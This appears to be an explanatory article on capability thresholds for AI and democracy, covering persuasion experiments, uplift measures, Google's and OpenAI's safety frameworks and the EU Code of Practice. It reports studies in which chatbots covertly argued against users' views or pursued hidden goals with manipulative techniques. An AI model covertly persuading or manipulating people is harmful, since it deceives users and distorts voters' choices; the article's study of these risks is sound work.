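# Capability thresholds of AI systems relevant to democratic governance

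## What a capability threshold is and where democratic government could be affected

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which, in the judgement of whoever sets it, an artificial intelligence (AI) system without safeguards could change a specified outcome. AI developers write such thresholds mainly for weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The same idea can be applied to democratic government by asking which abilities could alter how people elect representatives, make laws, run public offices and settle questions together, and how capable a system would have to be to do so.

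Persuasion is an obvious candidate for a capability threshold, but a recent experiment shows why measuring it is not enough. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) when a conversation offered an opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, an estimate too imprecise to rule out zero.

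The gap came from the setting, not from a lack of skill. In a separate survey experiment, the models behind the covert chatbot strongly shifted opinion on basic income when they could spend a whole conversation on it. In the covert group, 40 percent of people never encountered the argument, although the researchers had chosen a topic that comes up easily and had added features to steer people towards it. Those who did encounter it typically got about 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

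The 21-point figure alone is not enough to estimate the risk to an election. A change in someone's opinion on a policy may not change their vote or anything else they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) let people sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. They found no correlation between how much a chatbot set-up changed attitudes and how much it changed petition signing. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, and a one-point shift matters only in a close race.

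### Capability, propensity and uplift

A system's capability is what it can do under ideal conditions, and its propensity is what it tends to do in real use, roughly as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines them. The 21 points measure a capability. The experiment did not test propensity, because the researchers told the covert chatbot to argue for basic income, so it does not show whether a chatbot would start doing so without instruction.

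*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how often a model used manipulative techniques (propensity) separately from how far people changed their beliefs or choices (effect). Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, while others talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions. How often the model used the techniques did not reliably predict how far people changed their beliefs or choices.

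*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives propensity a larger role. Its example is a system that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate, and so is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A model that never tries to sway anyone will rarely do so, but once it does try, extra manipulative sentences may add little. For setting a threshold, counting manipulative sentences in a model's output therefore cannot replace measuring the output's effect on readers.

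Uplift is what a person or group can do with an AI system beyond what they could do without it. To measure it, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose comparing people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working by itself, and people working with the system. Their uplift ratio is

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI.

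Suppose a volunteer can write 10 distinct, plausible letters to a legislator in an evening, and 50 with a chatbot. Then U, the ratio of output with AI to output without it, is 5. If the volunteer could not do the task at all without AI, such as forging a recording of the legislator's voice, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. The AI-alone condition also matters, because if the chatbot can produce the same 50 letters on its own, the volunteer adds nothing and the assessment should focus on the system itself.

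A ratio leaves out scale, so a fivefold increase may still be very small in absolute terms. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, instead use expected harm: the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage per success. They then subtract the total without AI from the total with it. They designed this method for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It applies only partly to elections, because some of the damage can be measured in votes but lost trust in the count has no obvious unit.

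Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, so two reports of "significant uplift" may describe different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has applied it to what bad actors could do in the real world, and OpenAI has applied it to the gains of one model version over another.

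### Absolute, comparative and economic thresholds

A capability threshold is a line drawn on these measurements, usually with a consequence for crossing it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. Abilities often grow gradually, so choosing where to draw the line is partly a decision about when to act. A threshold can be stated in absolute, comparative or economic terms.

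An absolute threshold is met when a system can do a specified task. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for "High" cyber risk is met if a model can, for example, automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. Such thresholds are relatively easy to test, because testers can set the task and watch. But a system that can do the task may not change anything in practice. Google's cyber threshold requires additional harm at severe scale, so, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. In politics, an absolute threshold might be that a system can imitate a candidate's voice well enough to fool listeners, which some human impressionists could also do.

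A comparative threshold compares the system with a skilled person, for example by testing whether it persuades better than a trained canvasser or reads a bill more accurately than a parliamentary lawyer. The result depends on who that person is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many published thresholds refer to raising human capabilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI help. That omission matters more as AI use spreads, because a new system may far outperform an unaided lobbyist yet add almost nothing for one who already uses last year's model.

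An AI system crosses an economic threshold when it gets a result more cheaply than the existing method. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that AI conversations and standard campaign messages moved opinion by similar amounts when people had to pay attention to them. They estimate that conventional persuasion in the field costs about $100 per persuaded voter, and that the computing for one AI conversation costs about five cents.

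The $100 is the cost of changing one person's mind, so it can't be compared directly with the five cents, which covers only a conversation with someone who has already agreed to have one. In one of the studies, support for a policy was still about 5 points higher a month later, or roughly one lasting change for every twenty conversations. If that effect carried over to votes, which is a generous assumption, using AI would cost less than the $100 only if a campaign could bring each person to the conversation for less than about $5. Whether the system crosses this threshold therefore depends far more on the cost of getting people's attention than on the cost of computing. A system could also cross it without any new ability if one of the steps involved became cheaper.

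### Ceilings and floors

The company thresholds described above are ceiling thresholds, levels of ability above which a system is dangerous without safeguards. A floor threshold is a level of reliability below which nobody should give a system a public task. Floors concern governments as users of AI, and many public employees already use it. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited in *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026), 64 percent of US federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees reported using an AI application at least several times a week.

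Ceilings and floors call for different evidence, because an attacker can try again and a person claiming a benefit often cannot. If a system breaks into a voter-registration database on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. Even a 10 percent success rate can therefore be alarming. A system that decides benefit claims correctly nine times in ten has about a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of getting twenty claims in a row right, again assuming independence, so 90 percent accuracy can be far too low for a claims office.

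Testers checking a ceiling should therefore draw out the best performance the system can give, with every tool a determined user might add, while those checking a floor need to measure its ordinary performance, including in unusual cases. A system can be above a ceiling and below a floor at the same time.

### What each part of government needs in order to work

George and Klaus identify four areas where AI and democracy intersect: elections and campaigns, citizen deliberation, government services, and social cohesion. Legislatures span these areas and need separate treatment because legislators depend on particular kinds of information that AI can easily imitate.

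An election needs an accurate roll of eligible voters, a secret ballot, and a count that the losing side can check. Secrecy guards against bribery and threats because nobody else can confirm how a person voted. Voters also need enough true information to judge what each candidate would do. Persuasive chatbots could affect that information, but they have little bearing on the roll or the count, where the relevant ability is breaking into computer systems.

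Legislators need to know what their constituents want. Letters, calls and responses to consultations help partly because they take effort, so receiving many of them suggests that people care. When AI makes letters easy to write, a large number of them is weaker evidence of this, even if every letter states a real person's view. Legislators and their staff also need the time and expertise to understand what they are voting on.

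Public administration has to apply rules consistently and give reasons for its decisions, and some official has to answer for each one. If an office refuses someone's claim, that person must be able to learn why and appeal to someone who can reverse the refusal. An AI system that decides nearly every case correctly could still fail to meet these requirements if nobody can explain its mistakes.

Collective decision-making is the broadest of the four and includes referendums, public consultations and citizens' assemblies (groups of ordinary people, often chosen by lot, who study a question and make recommendations). It depends on participants who are real people, are each counted once and can hear one another's reasons, and on a result that reflects what they said.

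The threshold statements below are illustrations, not rules in force.

| Function | Abilities that could affect it | Example of a threshold statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Persuading people in conversation; fabricating audio and video; breaking into registration or results systems | A campaign can win one extra vote through AI conversations for less than $100, counting the cost of finding people willing to talk | Economic, ceiling |
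| Legislatures | Writing many distinct letters; drafting amendments; finding loopholes | Committee lawyers miss the real effect of an AI-drafted amendment more often than that of a skilled lobbyist's draft | Comparative, ceiling |
| Public administration | Applying rules to individual cases; reading documents; giving reasons | The system wrongly refuses no more claims than trained caseworkers do, and gives reasons that an appeal body can check | Comparative, floor |
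| Collective decision-making | Summarising thousands of submissions; drafting common statements; posing as participants | The system's summary of a consultation leaves out no position that 2 percent or more of participants hold | Absolute, floor |

### What counts as affecting democracy

George and Klaus observe that some people define democracy mainly by citizens' participation, some by representative institutions, and others by wider social conditions. The definition used changes where a capability threshold falls.

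In the narrowest sense, AI affects democracy when it changes the result of a vote. The threshold then depends as much on the margin of victory as on the AI system. Suppose one voter in five uses a chatbot with a hidden slant toward yes in a referendum, and the 1-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated is accurate. The yes vote would rise by 0.2 points, and the gap between yes and no would shift by 0.4 points. That could decide a very close referendum, but it wouldn't change the result of most others.

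AI can also weaken an institution without changing who wins. In 2024 a Romanian court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a Russian operation that used AI along with other digital tools. The country had to vote again, whether or not the operation had changed the result. If this kind of damage counts, the threshold is lower, because a system only has to be good enough to raise serious doubt about a result.

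A third possibility is that citizens lose their share in decisions even though election results stand and government offices run well. A legislature might replace public consultation with a model that predicts what the public would have answered. Even if the predictions were accurate, nobody would have taken part. High reliability makes this risk serious, because governments have more reason to hand work to a system that seldom fails. The same accuracy score may put a system above the minimum needed for one purpose and above the maximum acceptable for another.

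People disagree, partly along these lines, about where the important thresholds lie. Some place them in the model and think developers should define dangerous levels of ability and test each model against them. Critics reply that society sets the limit, because the practical effect of any ability depends on attention, trust, law and how quickly organisations adopt new tools. Others look beyond elections to the point at which AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers now need. A more hopeful view is that the important thresholds are the levels at which AI becomes good enough to help people make better collective decisions.

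## The view that developers should set thresholds for each model

The main argument for setting thresholds for each model is that a dangerous ability is much easier to deal with before release than after. Before release, one company holds the system and can test it as much as it wants, but afterwards millions of people may be using it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back. Google notes that whoever obtains the weights may also be able to remove the safeguards.

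Developers can also run tests that outsiders usually can't. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, using the best supporting software available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If a company writes down a threshold before the tests, staff and the public can hold the company to it when the results arrive and a launch date is close.

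In a recent example from cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. People who favour thresholds for each model want something similar for elections, with a defined level of manipulative ability, a test for it and a duty to act when a model reaches it.

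### How a threshold works at Google

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, contains such a level. The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm. Suppose a foreign group wants to keep one party's supporters at home on election day by having friendly chatbots talk to them for weeks. Google's staff would identify the minimum abilities a model would need for the plan to work. It would have to hold people's interest, work out how they vote and weaken their intention to turn out. Those abilities would define the critical capability level.

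Staff then run early warning evaluations, tests built around the scenario. In this case, they might measure how much conversations with the model reduce volunteers' intention to vote in a fictional election. Staff try to give the model the extra software and computing power that a real attacker would probably add. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the new abilities could undermine the earlier judgement.

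Models can improve a lot between assessments, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level to catch models that could cross that level before the next assessment. If the critical level were a 10-point fall in intention to vote, the alert might come at 7 points. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards such as more safety training, account monitoring or identity checks. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the original threshold was badly placed, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to know whether it was.

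When a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, which is a reasoned explanation, open to assessment by others, of why the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept it before external release. Staff can base the case on how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely Google plans to release the model and how often people have attempted such misuse. Google may also conclude that its release adds little risk if a competitor's public model is equally capable and poorly protected.

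Relaxing safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones makes sense for one company but works badly when several reason the same way, because each can cite the others as justification. OpenAI, for example, may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer. Google acknowledges the problem, writing that its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

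### Google's harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the manipulation level in September 2025, describing it as an extension of its research on how AI manipulates people. Version 3.1 still labels it exploratory. A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in situations that Google has identified as high-stakes, and if the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

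Google's threshold is hard to apply to the 21-point shift that Velez and colleagues measured. The shift looks like a substantial change in belief, but the experiment did not show a matching change in behaviour, and a survey answer about basic income may not count as a high-stakes context. Google gives no number for "substantially" or "severe", so two careful testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

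Google also has no lower level for manipulation. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far, these levels cover only weapons of mass destruction and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models. A system that could swing a few mayoral elections but not a national one might therefore never trigger the procedure.

For models that reach its manipulation threshold, Google recommends "security level 2+" to protect the weights from theft. This is the second of RAND's five security levels with added protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups, for example through background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends the same for its weapons and cyber thresholds, and considers its ordinary controls enough against misuse by its own staff. It recommends security level 3 for models that greatly accelerate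 AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

Google does not call for stricter security measures for manipulation because it thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. In its view, these reasons count against measures that would substantially hold back innovation.

The argument from slowness is convincing for harms such as propaganda that wears down trust in public institutions over a decade, because journalists, teachers and regulators have time to respond. It is less convincing for elections, which have fixed dates. A campaign of deceptive conversations in the final week could finish before anyone noticed it, and annulling the result afterwards, as a court did in Romania, is a drastic remedy. Both reasons concern the theft of weights, so neither would justify weak safeguards on a model that Google itself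 offers to the public.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI had a more detailed scale for persuasion than Google's, but dropped it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company reasoned that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, while a model can produce persuasive content up to its own skill level at almost no cost. It therefore compared models with human persuaders.

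| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with an average person | The equivalent of a large, cheap, moderately skilled workforce for campaigns, biased journalism and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
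| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states and interfering with democracy |

Only models rated medium or below after safeguards could be released, so a high rating for persuasion alone would have blocked a model's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took the upper levels seriously. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as expecting "superhuman persuasion" well before superhuman general intelligence.

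The upper half of the scale would have been difficult to test. Researchers can recruit trained canvassers for a comparison group, but it is unclear whom they would recruit as a country-wide change agent. The chatbots that Chen, Kalla and colleagues studied did about as well as standard campaign messages and would probably rate medium, but a 21-point shift from one conversation is harder to rate.

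In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. From then on, OpenAI would track a capability only if the risk it created met five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm
- measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: the harm could reach the company's definition of severe
- net new: nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
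- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, but it did not go through the criteria one by one. It added that many of these risks need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

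Election interference through persuasion meets some of these criteria more easily than others. The causal path is clear enough. The risk may also be net new, because Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated computing costs of five cents per conversation, and at that rate a million tailored conversations would cost about $50,000. Measuring the risk is harder, because the gap that Velez and colleagues found between open and covert argument suggests that a high score in a controlled test may be a poor guide to everyday use.

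The last criterion drew the sharpest objection. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can repair later, but argues that persuasion may not be one of them, because people may not want to undo what a system persuaded them to do. The argument is strong for the old critical level, where a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. It is weaker for the systems that researchers have tested, since even a 21-point shift falls far short of that level.

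Other critics objected to the decision's timing and scope. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the downgrade a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as their systems "seem to be inching up" on them. But an anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service, since persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly defined than a weapons risk.

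The anonymous researcher's point about testing is a good reason to doubt the old scale, but a weaker reason to drop persuasion from the framework. OpenAI created a "research" category for dangers that it could not yet measure well, and put nuclear risks and long-range autonomy there, but not persuasion. The episode also shows a general weakness of thresholds that companies set for themselves, because a company can remove one before any model reaches it.

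OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, classifies harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, as a systemic risk. It sets three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and considers many of these risks easier to address by monitoring use after release than by testing models beforehand.

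Monitoring has an advantage here because an influence operation may be visible only in the pattern of accounts and messages. A single persuasive reply looks much the same whether it was written for a student's debate practice or a foreign influence operation. But a developer can monitor only the use that passes through its own systems, not copies of a model that people run themselves. Monitoring also needs its own thresholds, and OpenAI does not state how large a campaign, or how strong an effect on voters, would require it to restrict a model.

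### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts, lists harmful manipulation in its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must address. The chapter defines this as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or individually tailored messages, whether the targets are whole populations or a few people who make important decisions. It draws particular attention to long conversations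 and to influence that people can't reasonably detect, and mentions damage to democratic processes. Because the definition isn't limited to voters, it could also cover a system that deceived a dozen legislators before a crucial vote.

Signatories must develop scenarios for this risk, test their models, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and keep monitoring after release. They must also define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but Samwald and colleagues do not allow this for the four listed risks. If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, and reduce the risk before going ahead.

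OpenAI signed the Code, but its public framework has no manipulation tiers, which seems hard to reconcile with this rule. However, OpenAI describes that framework as a summary, and the full version, which the Code entitles the EU's AI Office to see, may contain more. Google's single exploratory level is closer to the required form, although probably no one can measure "substantially" or "severe" without further definition.

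Anthropic also signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, so both have committed to measurable tiers for manipulation. Before the Code, according to thezvi, OpenAI's 2023 framework was unusual among leading companies' frameworks in covering persuasion. Meta's framework was a source for OpenAI's five criteria, and thezvi traces the "instantaneous or irremediable" test to it. Meta declined to sign the Code. It must still comply with the AI Act but can do so by other means. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

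Some democracy advocates consider the Code too vague to be very useful. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) welcomes the Code's mention of democratic processes but objects that they appear only under manipulation and in abstract terms. The organisation wants a separate category for civic discourse and elections, like the one in the EU's law on online platforms. This category would name specific dangers, such as synthetic calls that discourage people from voting, forged election records and attacks on voter databases.

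More detail would help, because a tester can design an experiment around calls that discourage voting more easily than around "democratic processes". But some of the dangers on the organisation's list do not depend on a new level of ability. Forging a plausible results sheet takes little skill, so a threshold for it would catch almost every current model. Secretive use of AI by public offices, also on the list, would be a problem even with a weak model because it concerns how governments behave. Rules for officials and quick ways to authenticate election records would address these dangers better than a test before release.

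### Why deaths and dollars do not measure harm to an election

Even a precise test of manipulation would leave open how much harm is too much. The company frameworks were designed mainly around physical and economic disasters, so they measure harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. In 2025, OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its later framework gives a much lower example, a single incident that a model materially contributes to and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

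Suppose a covert AI campaign changes the winner of a national election. Nobody dies, and holding the vote again costs $500 million. This would reach half the threshold for a severe incident under the second standard and barely count under the first, although millions of people have lost their choice of government. If the manipulation was spread across many unrelated conversations over several months, it might not count as a single incident.

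A company could try to include the later effects of the wrong candidate taking office, such as a recession or a war. It would then have to predict how each candidate would govern, and the same manipulation would count as severe if it helped one side and harmless if it helped the other, even though it wrongs voters in either case. A company that decides which models may be released should not be judging how candidates would govern.

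The choice of units does not fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI already defined catastrophic risk by deaths and dollars, but it still tracked persuasion because of its possible effect on elections, without converting that effect into either unit. The EU Code also allows risks to be assessed without such a conversion, since Samwald and colleagues accept qualitative estimates such as "unlikely" and "high" impact. These estimates avoid a false conversion, but someone still has to decide what counts as high.

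Votes would be a more natural unit for part of the harm. If a campaign reaches R voters and a share s of them switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by 2 × R × s. For example, if a campaign reaches 500,000 voters and 1 percent switch, those 5,000 people change the gap by 10,000 votes. A developer could define severe harm as a change large enough to reverse a typical close national election, and publish the margin it used. Lost trust in the count and people kept from voting would need separate measures. Tests on volunteers can help estimate s but not R, which depends on the campaign's budget, the platforms it uses and how many people are willing to talk to a chatbot about politics.

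## The view that society, not the model, sets the limit

Some researchers think a model's ability rarely limits the political harm it can do, because people's attention, their existing loyalties, the law and organisational habits limit that harm much sooner. They make four main claims: false content was already cheap to produce and few people wanted more of it, institutions adopt technology slowly, rival campaigns copy each other's tools, and many democracies face larger threats from other sources. These claims are independent, and some are much stronger than others.

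### False content was already cheap

A larger supply of false content matters only if people want more of it than they can find, or if producers can't make enough. *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) finds little evidence of either. The internet already holds many false posts that hardly anyone notices. Misinformation is usually free, while much good journalism is not, yet the average user sees very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find around the world but more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand depends partly on how a country is run.

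AI could also make falsehoods more convincing, but producers could already improve their images with Photoshop, and may often choose not to because polished content can look less authentic. Fact-checkers struggle more with real pictures taken out of context than with AI fakes. AI can also help reliable news outlets, and people see far more of their content. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content for misinformation to gain as many extra views. Suppose someone reads 98 reliable articles and 2 misleading ones a month. If reliable articles become 1 percent more appealing, that person reads about one more of them. Misleading articles would have to become 49 percent more appealing for that person to read one more of those.

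This calculation counts articles but doesn't measure their effects, and one false story about a candidate may do more harm than one extra accurate story does good. It also describes an average reader, while a small minority can decide a close election. Some kinds of deception don't depend on demand, since a voter who never sought out false information may still believe a phone call that gives the wrong polling date.

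The argument about quantity has held up better than the argument about quality. Doubts that AI could write unusually persuasive political content were reasonable in 2023, but later trials found large persuasive effects in conversation. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon now accepts that the most advanced models can change opinions, but maintains that messages still have to reach people and that people discount what they don't want to hear. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) found that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections.

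The 2023 commentary set aside as speculative the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them falsehoods. Velez and colleagues tested something similar in their eight-week experiment. The effect was small, which favours the sceptics, but the chatbot was an everyday assistant rather than a trusted companion. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. It may not apply where few news outlets have the money or freedom to correct a rumour.

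### Institutions adopt new technology slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes several stages between a technical advance and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage can take decades. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. The gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

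A benefits office would face similar delays. Even if a model could assess claims accurately tomorrow, the office would still need software that works with its records, a trial on real cases, retrained staff, an appeals process and perhaps a new law. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the problems caused by not modernising have become obvious.

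In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast AI transforms society. An impressive new model is therefore weak evidence against their view. Public offices reorganising themselves around AI within a year or two would be stronger evidence against it.

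But individual officials can start using AI before their employers adopt it. About 40 percent of US adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, though Narayanan and Kapoor caution that this figure doesn't account for how much they use it. A caseworker who pastes a file into a chatbot and follows its advice has changed how the state decides that case, even if the office hasn't been reformed.

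In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait either. For deliberate misuse, they instead consider whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Defenders often have an advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems and can find weaknesses first. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan expect real danger for poorly defended bodies such as schools, hospitals and small government agencies. A county office that keeps the voter roll could easily be one of these. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in public administration, but it offers little protection against sabotage of an election.

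### Rivals copy one another

If a tool helps one party this year, its opponents will probably have it by the next election. No party kept radio, television or social media to itself, though all three raised fears that one side would use them to manipulate voters. If AI conversations win a party 10,000 votes and its rival later gains the same number in the same way, the gap between them returns to what it would have been without AI.

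The effects cancel only if both parties can afford the tool and are willing to use it, and it works equally well for each. Deceptive uses are the least likely to cancel, because a party that refuses to fake recordings gains nothing from being able to. A foreign government's campaign may also have no equivalent on the other side.

AI use by both parties may harm an election even when the votes each gains cancel out. If both use AI calls to discourage each other's supporters, the margin may stay the same while turnout falls. If both spread fabricated recordings, voters have less reason to believe a genuine one. Copying therefore limits how long one party can keep an advantage, but it can increase the damage to the election.

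### Larger threats come from elsewhere

Just over a quarter of the world's people now live in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016, and the decline began years before chatbots came into wide use. Simon points to elected leaders who violate the rule of law and weaken the checks on their power, sometimes with the support of business and media elites. Simon calls AI's persuasive power "the least of anyone's problems" by comparison, and worries more that careless use of AI by governments, politicians and news organisations could further reduce trust in institutions that many people already distrust.

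The comparison is useful for deciding where to spend money and attention, but a smaller threat can still be serious, and the threats may add to one another. Rising inequality is a strong predictor of democratic decline. If AI replaced many office workers and new jobs appeared slowly, the resulting anger could help leaders who promise to override institutions. A model could contribute to this just by being good at accounting, and a test of its ability to manipulate people would not detect that risk. This supports the claim that people should look beyond the model, but it is also a reason to worry about AI's effect on democracy.

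### How a society can adapt

If these arguments are broadly right, much of the protection has to come from outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. For example, a model asked to announce a change of polling place may lack the information to tell whether the place has really changed. Phone companies, online platforms and election offices are often better placed to find out.

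*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) organises such defences around a chain of events in which developers create an ability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. The company thresholds described earlier mostly affect the first two steps. Adaptation means reducing the expected harm from an ability that already exists and has spread. A society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it so that it does less initial harm, or remedy the consequences.

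One example is election manipulation. The harmful use is creating synthetic media, the initial harm is that voters believe something false that matters to the election, and the impact is a result that does not reflect the voters' will, or a loss of trust that leads to instability. For instance, two days before an election, thousands of people might receive a call in the cloned voice of a local official saying that their polling place has moved.

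A government can make election interference a crime, within the limits of free speech. Platforms can require proof that a person is behind each new account, which makes it harder to spread a claim through automated accounts. Criminal penalties will probably deter a local campaign worker more than someone abroad whom the police cannot reach.

As defences once the calls have gone out, Bernardi and colleagues suggest public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content, corrections attached to online posts, and records that show where a recording came from. Some of these may work much better than others. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested ways to reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Warning people in advance lowered their general trust in AI-generated information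 but did not significantly reduce the article's effect on their reasoning. Correcting the article afterwards did reduce that effect, but only combining the warning and the correction removed it entirely.

These results suggest that a general campaign about cloned voices would be a poor substitute for quickly telling the people who received the fake calls that their polling place has not moved. Simon, Altay and Mercier worry that alarming messages about AI will also make people distrust accurate news.

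The last resort is to remedy the damage. An impartial investigation can establish what happened and may preserve trust in the result. In extreme cases, authorities can rerun the vote, as they have in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia. Bernardi and colleagues rightly urge caution. If reruns were easy to obtain, losing candidates would have an incentive to exaggerate every fake, and a foreign attacker could force a new election just by leaving convincing evidence of interference.

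### Thresholds that depend on a country's defences

Avoidance measures lower the number of attempts, defence lowers their chance of success, and remedies reduce the lasting damage. Each of these is a factor in the expected-harm calculation that Anterola and colleagues proposed.

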